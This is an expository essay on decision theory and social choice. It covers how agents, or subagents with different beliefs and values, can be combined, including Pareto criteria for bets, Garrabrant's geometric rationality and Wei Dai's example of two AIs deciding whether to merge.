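Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test with two conditions. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is at least one belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The experts' majority rule passes because they would all prefer it under any shared belief. The colour rule fails because no shared belief would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to half the cake. If $r$ is the chance of red, Alice prefers the colour rule only when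 $30r > 20$, so $r$ must be above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only when $30(1-r) > 20$, so $r$ must be below 1/3.

The test allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In an example from the same paper, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30% but would still fund the start-up for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's belief, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

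Gilboa and colleagues also prove a test for a shared belief that doesn't use probabilities. Such a belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the change raises their weighted utility in at least one state of the world. With equal weights on Alice and Bob, the colour rule yields ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 on red and the same on green, while the even rule yields 20 on both. This one weighting is enough to rule out a shared belief, because the bet reduces the owners' total utility from 40 to 30 whichever colour appears.

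*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter test, under which each party must think that the change benefits everybody, not just themselves. In its example, a father tells his daughter that her trade is in bad faith because, by her own beliefs, she is profiting from her partner's mistake. By Alice's beliefs, the colour rule cuts Bob's expected utility from 20 to 3. If parts of one mind owe each other the good faith the father expects between strangers, Alice shouldn't offer Bob the bet.

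Gilboa and colleagues point out that the no-betting test has a loophole, because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose we add a third tint, blue, and the colour rule would give both owners endless cake if blue appeared. Both are certain that blue will never appear, but the bet now passes the test because they would both choose the colour rule if they shared a strong enough belief in blue. Whoever applies the test therefore has to decide which possibilities to take seriously. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who don't reason from a single set of probabilities.

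### Judging a bet under every belief

Although the colour rule fails the no-betting test, the test doesn't rank the even rule above it. The test requires everyone to prefer a change by their own beliefs, and neither owner wants to move from the colour rule to the even rule. The two rules are therefore unranked, and if the robot already followed the colour rule, the test would give no reason to stop.

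Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, offer a criterion that does rank them. They begin with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the stuffing of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

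An observer can judge the colour rule inferior without knowing which owner is right about the tint. Under the belief-neutral criterion, one plan is inferior to another if it yields less total welfare under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs are the parties' own and all weighted averages of them. With the owners weighted equally, the colour rule yields a total of 30 instead of 40 under any belief about the tint, so it is inferior.

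Brunnermeier and colleagues have a second version for observers who don't want to choose weights. In this version, a plan is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for one party and worse for none. By Alice's beliefs, the colour rule is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give her the whole cake 85% of the time and otherwise cut it, which would be worth 28.5 to her and still 3 to him. A similar improvement exists under every belief between hers and Bob's, so the colour rule is inefficient by this standard too. The even rule is efficient under all these beliefs, because no plan can give the two owners a total of more than 40.

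The criterion does not classify a bet as good or bad when its net effect depends on whose beliefs are right. If Wilson had feared that the pillow was poisonous, and cutting it open would have removed a danger to the public, the bet would have produced a net gain under his beliefs and a net loss under Stiglitz's.

Brunnermeier and colleagues call their approach paternalistic, and they justify it by assuming the observer knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They set aside people who merely start from different priors, as Alice and Bob do. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of disagreement, but the case for overruling people is weaker when nobody has reasoned badly. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) takes up the same problem and works out how a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted should choose among them.

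The case also depends on what a probability is. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their distinction disappears if probabilities are merely part of the mathematics that describes a person's choices. Exchanging cake on green for cake on red would then be like exchanging a banana for an apple, which nobody objects to. They reply that people argue about probabilities, consult experts on them and change their minds about them, but don't do this with their taste in fruit. The reply works well for a forecast about a sensor. It is less convincing for an updateless machine if, as Demski suggests, its probabilities measure how much it cares about each branch of events, because trades between those branches would be more like exchanging fruit.

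### When the bet wastes nothing

The cake example strengthens the case against betting because cutting the cake creates extra value. If half a cake were worth 15 instead, the owners' utilities would total 30 whatever the robot did, and the colour rule would only transfer utility from one owner to the other.

Both still expect 27 from the colour rule, so they now gain 12 by betting instead of 7. A floor of 10 now lowers what each expects from 27 to 19, whereas it lowered it only to 23.5 when half a cake was worth 20.

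The belief-neutral objection no longer applies, because total welfare is 30 under either rule and every belief, and no alternative can help one owner without hurting the other. The arrangement still narrowly fails the no-betting test. Alice gains on average only if the chance of red is above one half, and Bob only if it is below one half. At exactly one half, neither would care which rule the robot followed.

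If half a cake were worth only 10, the colour rule would pass the test, because both owners would prefer it under any shared belief that put the chance of red between 1/3 and 2/3. The total would rise from 20 to 30. The colour would serve as a coin toss for something that is worth more whole. But the rule would again fail the test when compared with a real coin toss, because it adds only the bet.

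Much of the case against betting is therefore that it can be wasteful, which happens when the loser's last slice is worth more than the winner's extra one. In a pure transfer, the remaining objections are Mongin's point about reasons and the fact that one owner gets no cake. Someone who still wants to guarantee Bob a share has to argue that his having some cake matters in itself, even if the total is no larger and he was happy to risk his share.

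### Keeping beliefs apart from values

The original cake shows why the robot can't easily avoid the problem by forming one opinion about the tint and, separately, one view of how much each owner's cake matters.

Let the robot put a probability $r$ on red, and let $V_A$, $V_H$ and $V_B$ be the values it assigns to giving Alice the whole cake, cutting it in half and giving Bob the whole cake. Both owners prefer half the cake to a fair coin toss for all of it. A robot that respects their agreement needs

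$$V_H > \tfrac12 V_A+\tfrac12 V_B$$

Both also prefer the colour rule to half the cake, so it needs

$$rV_A+(1-r)V_B > V_H$$

Together these imply

$$\left(r-\tfrac12\right)(V_A-V_B)>0$$

To respect everything its owners agree on, the robot must either think red more likely and care more about Alice, or think green more likely and care more about Bob. It therefore cannot treat them impartially in either its beliefs or how much it cares about each.

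Members have even less room for compromise when there are more options to agree about. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that such a group must adopt a single member's probabilities. Mongin proved another version of the problem in 1995, for members who satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. Gilboa and colleagues summarize the two results as showing that a group that meets even a mild Pareto condition cannot combine its members' probabilities and utilities and still obey those axioms.

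Every way out gives something up:

| Way out | What happens to the cake | What the owners give up |
|---|---|---|
| Let influence follow accuracy, as in Critch's theorem | Colour rule | Protection for the values of a poor forecaster |
| Average beliefs and values separately | Cut in half | Some plans that both prefer |
| Bargain after each observation | Cut in half | Some plans that both prefer, including ones that are better in every state |
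| Approve only changes that pass the no-betting test | No ranking of the two rules | A complete guide to action |

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler average beliefs and utilities separately. They require a group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. The robot must then respect the owners' dislike of the coin toss, since both know the odds, but it can ignore their enthusiasm for the colour rule.

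This solution can still learn from experience if the robot keeps two sets of weights. One set, $v_i$, measures how far it trusts each subagent's forecasts and follows Bayes' rule. The other, $w_i$, measures how much each subagent's interests count and never changes. After observing $o$, the robot chooses the action that makes

$$\sum_i w_i\,E_P[U_i\mid o,a]$$

as large as possible, where $P$ is the average of the subagents' beliefs weighted by $v_i$. Everyone's interests now depend on the same pooled forecast, whereas in Critch's formula the robot uses each owner's own beliefs to judge that owner's prospects.

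Suppose that all the weights start at one half. The robot puts the chance of red at 50% and plans to cut the cake. When the sensor shows red, its trust in Alice's forecasts rises to 90%. If a second cake is coming and the owners make the same forecasts about its color, the robot now puts the chance of red at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. It still cuts both cakes, since Bob's weight in deciding who eats remains one half even though the weight on his forecasts has fallen to 10%.

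The same procedure also works for the experts. They all have the same utility function, so the fixed weights make no difference and the group acts on its pooled forecast. Starting from equal trust, it adopts whichever treatment two of the three results support and gets the full 0.53. Separating the two kinds of weight therefore avoids the inertia of bargaining after the data, and Bob doesn't lose his cake because of a bad forecast. The combined agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with one prior and one utility function.

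Pooling forecasts also fits something Critch told Filan he hoped for. He wanted researchers to design mechanisms that let the institutions governing powerful AI share what they know, so that fewer of those institutions lose out through ignorance.

To keep their shares fixed, the owners must give up the colour rule, so each expects 20 instead of 27. They also need a common scale for their utilities, which a Nash bargain would not require. They may have reasons to misreport their beliefs too, a problem Critch raises for shared machines in general. With fixed weights on values, an owner who exaggerates a forecast to steer the robot risks only being trusted less next time.

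Separate weights make sense for two owners of a robot, whose appetites have nothing to do with the colour of a cake, but much less sense for a machine that is learning what people value. If it kept equal weights on wanting puppies and wanting rainbows, it would always make rainbows because they take fewer resources, however clearly people showed that they loved puppies. Each subagent's values in such a machine are a claim about the world, and if its weight is fixed, evidence against that claim can't reduce its influence.

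## Geometric rationality and the rejection of independence

An agent that strikes a single Nash bargain over a complete policy behaves like an expected-utility maximizer, because its policy maximizes some weighted sum of its subagents' expected utilities. If the agent instead uses the Nash product to rank every pair of options it meets, there may be no single set of weights that fits all its choices. Garrabrant (2022), in the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, accepts this and gives up the independence axiom, which forbids an agent from reversing a preference when the same third prospect is mixed into both options. He thinks the axiom stops an agent from being fair to its own parts.

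### Averaging by multiplication

The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the geometric average of 4 and 9 is 6, while their ordinary average is 6.5. With unequal weights, we raise each number to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If any number with a positive weight is zero, the average is zero.

Garrabrant applies this to an agent that has several utility functions $U_i$ with weights $w_i$. Each function gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1. To judge a lottery $L$, which assigns a probability to each outcome, the agent works out the lottery's expected utility under each function and takes the geometric average of the results:

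$$G(L)=\prod_i\big(E_L[U_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

The agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger $G$. If all the weight is on one utility function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so this definition of a rational agent is broader than the usual one and still includes almost every agent that met the usual one.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a hat, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If Alice gets it with probability $p$, the score is $p^{w_A}(1-p)^{w_B}$, which is largest when $p=w_A$. With equal weights, the agent prefers a fair coin toss to giving the hat to either of them outright. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because it values the toss at the average of the two results, which can't exceed both. It must favour Alice, favour Bob, or be indifferent to how the hat is allocated.

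The same calculation yields Thompson sampling. Suppose each action has an advocate who only wants that action chosen and whose weight is the probability that the action is best. The geometric average is largest when each action is chosen with probability equal to its advocate's weight. The calculation also yields Bayes' rule when it is used to divide probability among hypotheses, with none going to those the evidence has ruled out. The remaining hypotheses share the probability in proportion to their earlier weights.

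Whether an agent breaks the independence axiom depends on the order in which it averages over outcomes and over subagents. A Kelly bettor maximizes the geometric average of wealth over possible outcomes, which is the same as maximizing expected utility with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function. StrivingForLegibility (2024) proves in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* that agents remain expected-utility maximizers under a family of such averages, even if we take the geometric average of several subagents' geometric averages. An agent breaks independence only if it first takes each subagent's expected utility and then multiplies across subagents. A coin toss for the hat scores well under this procedure because each subagent has half a hat in expectation before the agent multiplies.

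In this definition, every utility function shares the lottery's one set of probabilities, so the definition doesn't cover Alice and Bob's dispute over the tint of the cake. To include it, we have to let each subagent calculate its expectation using its own beliefs. StrivingForLegibility writes the ordinary weighted average this way, and it reduces to a single expectation, as we would expect from Critch's theorem. The geometric version is the Nash bargain with a disagreement point of zero, which, as we saw, chooses the colour rule over the even rule. An agent can therefore reject independence and still let Bob bet away his cake.

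### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is strong enough that the couple would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice thinks is about as good as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

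| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the product ranks options in the same order as the geometric average. Boston beats Atlanta by 0.16 to 0.12. The couple will go to California if the offer comes, and they need to decide in advance where to go if it doesn't.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
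|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.370 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. Both plans include the same 80% chance of California, so under the independence axiom the couple should still prefer Boston. Their preference reverses because the chance of California greatly raises Bob's expected utility. Switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers his expected utility by 0.04 and raises Alice's by the same amount, but that is less than 5% of his total and 10% of hers. With these utilities, the plan with Atlanta is better whenever the chance of California is above 25% and below 100%.

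### Weights that depend on the options

We can still describe each of these decisions as expected-utility maximization. The weights implied by a Nash bargain are inversely proportional to the subagents' gains. In Boston, Alice and Bob each get 0.4, so the implied weights are equal, and Boston and Atlanta tie at 0.4. Once California is a possibility, Alice expects 0.44 and Bob 0.84 from the better plan, so the implied weights are about 66% for Alice and 34% for Bob. With those weights, Atlanta scores 0.46 and Boston 0.40.

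No fixed pair of weights explains both choices. A couple that maximized a weighted sum would strictly prefer Boston to Atlanta only if Alice had less than half the weight, and would strictly prefer Atlanta as the fallback only if she had more than half. Nor would any other utility function over the three places help. If $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$ are the values of Atlanta, Boston and California, the first choice requires $V_B>V_A$ and the second requires

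$$0.8V_C+0.2V_A>0.8V_C+0.2V_B$$

The California terms cancel, leaving $V_A>V_B$.

In Critch's theorem, weights change because one subagent has predicted better than another. Here they change because the available options have changed, even though nobody has made a prediction. Any single decision by the couple would be indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximizer's, but over several decisions their weights would appear to move towards whichever of them had the poorer prospects. Geometric UDT avoids this by bargaining once, over a complete policy, and then keeping the fair prior that results.

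The product also depends on where each utility scale has its zero. If we lower all of Alice's utilities by 0.3, her own choices stay the same, but Atlanta now beats Boston by 0.06 to 0.04 even when California is not an option. Zero serves as the disagreement point, and Garrabrant admits he has no account of where it should come from.

### A penny to switch to Boston

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that leaves it worse off overall. Suppose a trader offers the couple a free choice between the two plans, and they choose the one with Atlanta as the fallback. California falls through, and the trader offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they look only at the two cities still open to them, Boston has the larger product, so they pay. They end up in Boston, a penny poorer than if they had chosen the plan with Boston at the start.

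Garrabrant replies that the couple would turn the trader away. They chose Atlanta because Bob does so well in the possible worlds where he gets the job, and losing the job in this one doesn't change that reason. Like the updateless agent that pays Omega after the coin has landed on tails, they follow the policy that was best in advance. Garrabrant thinks they can do this even if they never made a plan. Suppose Bob gets the offer and they decide to go, but the funding for the job disappears overnight. Although they have never discussed Atlanta and Boston, they may reason that they would have chosen Atlanta, and go there.

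One reader found it hard to say what the couple's preference for Boston means if they refuse to act on it. The best answer is probably that they prefer Boston when California was never possible, and that having had an 80% chance of California puts them in a different situation, even though they are choosing between the same two cities. Another reader pointed out that Bob would still be happier in Boston, which is true, but Garrabrant's claim is about what the couple prefers.

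The updateless reply depends on the moment from which we judge the plan. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows how much the choice of moment matters. He examines a moral view that gives more weight to benefits for people whose expected well-being is lower. If the weighting is logarithmic, this view ranks prospects exactly as the equal-weight geometric average does. His objection applies to every version of the view, and we can illustrate it with a numerical example for this one.

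A fair coin is about to land, and the agent will then choose for Alice and Bob.

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (Alice, Bob) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.25 |
| Tails (Alice, Bob) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.9 |

An agent that waits for the coin toss and then maximizes the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities picks the equal option either way, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is greater than 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Alice and Bob each expect 0.5 from this plan. If the agent always picked the unequal option, each would expect ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.575. Maximizing the product after the toss therefore makes them both worse off. Alice and Bob agree about the odds, so their shared preference for the other plan doesn't come from conflicting beliefs.

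An agent that chooses its plan before the toss and sticks to it avoids this loss. Gustafsson calls such an agent resolute and asks why it should be bound by the plan it makes just before the toss, rather than one made at some other time. A model of the same situation that starts earlier could give a different answer. Suppose Alice once had an excellent chance of a job she would have loved, but it came to nothing. A plan made while she still had that chance might give the fallback city to Bob.

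Gustafsson considers two ways to choose the plan's starting point. The plan could start from each agent's first choice. But if Alice chooses on heads and Bob chooses on tails, and neither has made a choice before, each picks the equal option and the original problem remains. The plan could instead start at the beginning of time, but it isn't clear that people who might never have existed had any expectations then. A machine that starts with a prior over a fixed list of subagents has a more natural starting point, but Gustafsson's problem returns if the machine later forms a subagent that its prior left out.

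### Other ways to treat the couple

One critic argued that the couple could be fair without breaking the independence axiom. Their shared utility function could match Bob's if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. Maximizing its expected value would take them to California with the offer and to Atlanta without it. The critic thought it more natural for an agent to care about events than to have preferences that shift with its own probabilities.

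This utility function reproduces the couple's plan, but under it they would also choose Atlanta if the chance of an offer had been only one in a hundred, and in that case the product favours Boston. To match the product in every case, they would have to treat Atlanta after a good chance of California as a different outcome from Atlanta after a poor chance. They can do that, but almost any choices fit expected utility if we describe the outcomes finely enough, and the independence axiom then rules out almost nothing.

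Another critic thought that compensation would serve the couple better than fairness. They could agree to move to Boston if California fell through, with Bob more than compensating Alice for her loss. Both would then be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that if they could freely transfer utility at some exchange rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He chose a decision as large as where to live because he doubted that either could fully compensate the other. With the utilities above, Alice loses 0.2 by moving to Boston and Bob gains 0.2, so compensation helps only if Bob can benefit Alice by more than he gives up, perhaps through money or decades of housework.

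A third reader wanted the couple to give more of their resources to whoever has had less luck. When California falls through, Bob is the unlucky one, yet under the plan he goes to Atlanta, which is worth only 0.2 to him. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that this conflict is hard to avoid. They start from economic models in which people care about fairness but outcomes involve no risk, and consider two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries. If we apply expected utility theory to the group's ranking of outcomes, we keep independence but lose ex ante fairness (fairness in people's prospects). If we replace each person's outcome with their expected utility, we may keep ex ante fairness, but we lose both independence and fairness in the final result. The geometric average is an extension of the second kind, and Bob's 0.2 is an example of the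 unfair results it allows.

In the exchange about compensation, Garrabrant asked whether the critic thought Bob could have preferences and, if so, why the couple couldn't. The critic answered with Harsanyi's theorem, the usual argument for a weighted sum. The theorem shows that a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximize expected utility and the group respects the members' unanimous preferences. The critic concluded that the product doesn't describe preferences. The critic allowed that a group might have good reasons to use it, for example because its members would otherwise lie or because they lack information, but said that it is then a decision procedure and that calling it a form of rationality confuses people.

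Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their own conflicting preferences as the couple treat theirs. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the group obeys the independence axiom, which is the point in dispute. But it does show that a group that wants this kind of fairness has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

Another objection is that it makes no sense for an agent to randomize deliberately. Probabilities describe what an agent knows, so an agent that knows what it is about to do would have to ignore that knowledge to give the action a 50% chance. The agent can still toss a coin, since nobody knows how it will land. But once Alice wins the toss, giving her the hat scores zero and tossing again scores more, so an agent that ranked its options afresh each time would keep tossing and never give the hat to anyone. To act on its preference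 for a coin toss, the agent has to be updateless or make some other commitment.

### Two AIs that would not merge

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had reached a similar conclusion about independence fourteen years before Garrabrant. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get employees to serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could build a third AI to act for them both.

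He soon found a problem with this. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

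Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. If the new AI has a 91% chance of succeeding with paperclips and a 90% chance with staples, it will make only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It would agree to an AI that gave each goal about an even chance of being pursued, but no expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers choosing between two goals at random to pursuing the better one. Maximizing the product of their expected utilities does favor an even chance. If the new AI picks paperclips with probability $p$, the product is $0.91p\times0.90(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=1/2$ whatever the two success rates are.

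Years later, a reader of the case proposed a simple answer in which the two AIs hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. The new AI obeys the independence axiom, and the preference for a toss belongs to the agreement that created it. Dai's case therefore shows that expected utility can't describe what the makers wanted, but not that merged AIs will behave unusually once they are running. The two AIs have to hand over their power before the toss, because a loser that still had any would want to back out.

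Another reader noted that the odds each AI would accept also depend on how well it would do in a war. Dai's even chance suits two AIs of about equal strength, but a stronger one could hold out for better odds.

In Dai's second case, the AIs have different beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merged into an AI with the average of their priors, it would give each guess a 45% chance. An attempt would then be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged AI would try neither guess. The two AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

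Under Critch's later theorem, the two AIs would accept a merger into an AI that judged each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. This AI would try both guesses, and it would still be an expected-utility maximizer with a mixture prior. But the even-handed AI that they turned down was arguably right. At most one guess can be correct, so if each AI keeps whatever it finds, two attempts bring them at most 3 in total and use up dollars worth 4. The total falls whoever is right, as it did in Stiglitz and Wilson's plan to cut open a pillow. Dai took both cases as evidence that standard rationality is too narrow for groups. The paperclip case is better evidence for this, because its two AIs don't disagree about any fact.

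### One gamer or five

How much a geometric average protects a preference depends on whether we count that preference as one subagent or several. Garrabrant illustrates this with someone who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to playing video games. At first, this person divides their time in those proportions. The world-saving part then proposes that they find out whether they have an unusually good chance of saving their world, work full time if they do, and play games all day if they don't. They would spend more time on games on average, and more worlds would be saved.

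To make this exact, suppose there are five equally likely types of world, numbered 1 to 5, and that an hour of work in world $i$ is $i$ times as effective as an hour in world 1. Let $p_i$ be the share of time spent working in world $i$. If one subagent represents the love of games in all five worlds, the person maximizes

$$\Big(\sum_i i\,p_i\Big)^{2/3}\Big(5-\sum_i p_i\Big)^{1/3}$$

The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three.

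Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the person. The part that wants to save the world may care equally about every possible world, but the part that wants to play games wants to play them in this one. Even before it knows which world it is in, it would accept fewer games in total to have them spread evenly. He therefore divides it into five subagents, each of which has one-fifteenth of the total weight and cares only about games in its own world. The person now maximizes

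$$\Big(\sum_i i\,p_i\Big)^{2/3}\prod_i(1-p_i)^{1/15}$$

and the solution is $p_i=(i-1)/i$. To prove it, write $S$ for $\sum_i i\,p_i$ and take fifteen numbers: ten copies of $S$, and $10i(1-p_i)$ for each of the five worlds. They always add up to 150, so their ordinary average is 10. A geometric average can never exceed the ordinary one, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. Setting every number to 10 gives $1-p_i=1/i$, which also makes $S$ equal to 10, as required.

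This table compares the share of time spent working under each arrangement. The third row gives the share if the person strikes a separate bargain in each world, with no trade between worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Total work, by effect | Total play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent for games | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 | 2 |
| Five subagents for games | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 10 | 2.28 |
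| Separate bargains | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 10 | 1.67 |

Dividing the love of games into five guarantees some play in every world and reduces the effect of the work by a sixth. Compared with separate bargains, this gets as much work done and allows more play overall, though less in worlds 4 and 5. Garrabrant notes that one could argue for more play in those two worlds, because the parts of the person in other worlds aren't there to enforce the deal.

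Earlier, we saw that splitting a party into identical copies makes no difference if the copies divide its exponent among themselves. That result doesn't cover these five subagents, because each wants something different. Garrabrant warns that if subagents are too small, the agent may spread its effort proportionally over everything and never maximize anything. He would use ordinary averaging within each subagent and the geometric average only between them, but this doesn't settle where one subagent ends and the next begins.

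The same kind of division would protect Bob's share of the cake. Suppose we treat each owner as two parties, one who eats if the sensor shows red and one who eats if it shows green, each caring only about their own colour. If all four have equal power, the robot cuts the cake whatever the sensor shows, as it does when the owners bargain after the reading. We could instead divide each owner's power between their two parties according to that owner's forecast. The Bob who eats on red then has a ninth as much power as the Alice who eats on red, and after a red reading the robot gives her the whole cake 70% of the time and cuts it the other 30%. Each owner expects 24.9 from this plan, compared with 27 from the colour rule and 20 from the even rule. Bob still loses most of his share if his forecast is bad, but he loses all chance of cake only if he was certain that the sensor would not show red.

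## Can an agent with guaranteed shares be exploited?

Any rule that guarantees Bob his half of the cake also blocks a bet that he and Alice both want. A critic can argue that this makes the agent exploitable. If every subagent wants the bet, an outsider can arrange it for a fee. The subagents could avoid the fee by agreeing to drop the guarantee. The critic concludes that an agent with guaranteed shares will either lose value or fail to keep its guarantees for long.

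### A broker for the cake

Suppose the robot always cuts the cake in half, and the owners may do what they like with their slices. A broker offers to take the slice of whichever owner forecast the wrong colour and give it to the other. Each owner expects 27 units of utility with this deal and 20 without it. If a dollar is worth one unit to each owner, the broker can charge each of them almost $7.

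If the fee is $6, both accept, since each expects to gain 1. Whichever colour appears, their utilities then add up to 30 − 12 = 18, when they could have had 40. The broker gets 12 of the missing 22. The other 10 is lost because the loser's slice is worth less to the winner than it was to the loser.

The broker could also take the fee in cake, by keeping the loser's slice three times out of four and giving it to the winner the other time. Alice would still expect 0.9 × (20 + ¼ × 10) = 20.25, so she would agree, and so would Bob.

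The critic is therefore right that an outsider can profit from the owners. But most guarantees exist to prevent this bet, and the owners lose 10 by making it even if nobody charges them. The broker succeeds because the guarantee ends when the robot hands over the slices. If the owners had to eat their own slices immediately, the broker would have no bet to arrange.

The charge of exploitation is stronger when the bet itself doesn't lower the owners' total utility. If half a cake is worth 15, their utilities add up to 30 with or without the bet, and the broker can charge each of them almost $12. At $11 each, they keep only 8 between them. The fee accounts for the whole loss, and they could have avoided it by betting with each other. If half a cake is worth only 10, they may even gain from using a broker with a low fee. At $4 each, they end up with 22 between them, compared with 20 under the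 even rule.

### What it means to exploit a group

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if your degree of belief in a claim is $q$, you should be willing to pay $q$ dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone who was 90% sure of red and 90% sure of green would pay $1.80 for two tickets, only one of which could win. These beliefs break the rules of probability, and a cunning bettor can always profit from someone whose beliefs do.

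Alice and Bob break no rules, but a broker can sell her a ticket on red and him a ticket on green for 85 cents each. The broker collects $1.70 and pays out $1. *Should we agree?* (2022), an essay on the case for consensus, notes that whenever two members of a group give different probabilities to the same claim, each will accept some bet such that the two bets together are certain to lose the group money.

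The loss appears only when we add up what the members have. Alice and Bob each expect to gain 5 cents on average, but after a red reading she is 15 cents richer and he is 85 cents poorer, a combined loss of 70 cents. Unlike the victim of a money pump, neither has made a series of choices that left them worse off by their own standards. Their combined loss might not matter to anyone if they were strangers, but it does matter if they share their money, as parts of one mind do, or if someone else depends on both of them.

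A shared budget also makes the Dutch book easier to prevent. If both must approve every purchase, Bob will veto the ticket on red and Alice the ticket on green. If the broker offers the two tickets as a package, both can see that it costs $1.70 and pays $1. An outsider can exploit their disagreement this way only if each can spend without the other's approval. A market between Alice and Bob would also protect them, because Alice won't pay a broker 85 cents for a ticket that Bob will sell her for 50. An agent that bans bets among its subagents gives up the protection of this market.

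Some subagents would recognise that the offer is meant to exploit them. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* describes players wearing coloured hats in the dark. Suppose there are three players and two equally likely colours. Each player would pay $3 for a bet that pays $4 if the hats don't all match. When the light goes on, at least one player sees two matching hats. That player now thinks there is a one-half chance that the hats don't all match, and so should apparently be willing to sell the same bet for $2. The bookmaker would then make $1 whatever the colours were.

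The paper argues that a rational player wouldn't volunteer to sell the bet, whether she cares about her own winnings or the group's. If all three hats match, the other players see matching hats too, and one of them could sell the bet just as well. If the hats don't match, she is the only volunteer, and the sale costs the group $2. Her offer therefore affects the group's winnings only when the bet loses money.

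This reasoning protects subagents whose beliefs differ because they have seen different evidence. It doesn't help Alice and Bob, who already know each other's forecasts and differ only in their priors. They learn nothing from the broker's offer, so they both buy.

### A contract about pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that subagents have reason to agree to give up their vetoes even if no outsider is trying to exploit them. Their example is a two-member committee that has to share a pizza.

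| Topping | Worth to John | Worth to David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The committee gets several chances to swap its pizza for one with a random topping, and John and David can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee can therefore get stuck with mushroom when it could have swapped to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

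Before any offers arrive, John and David could each agree by contract to give up that veto. The committee would then rank the toppings in one order: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether the contract benefits both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they expect 10 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 30 to go from anchovy to pepperoni over many dinners. David would gain 2 on each of the first 10 and lose 1 on each of the other 30, for a net loss of 10, while John would gain 50.

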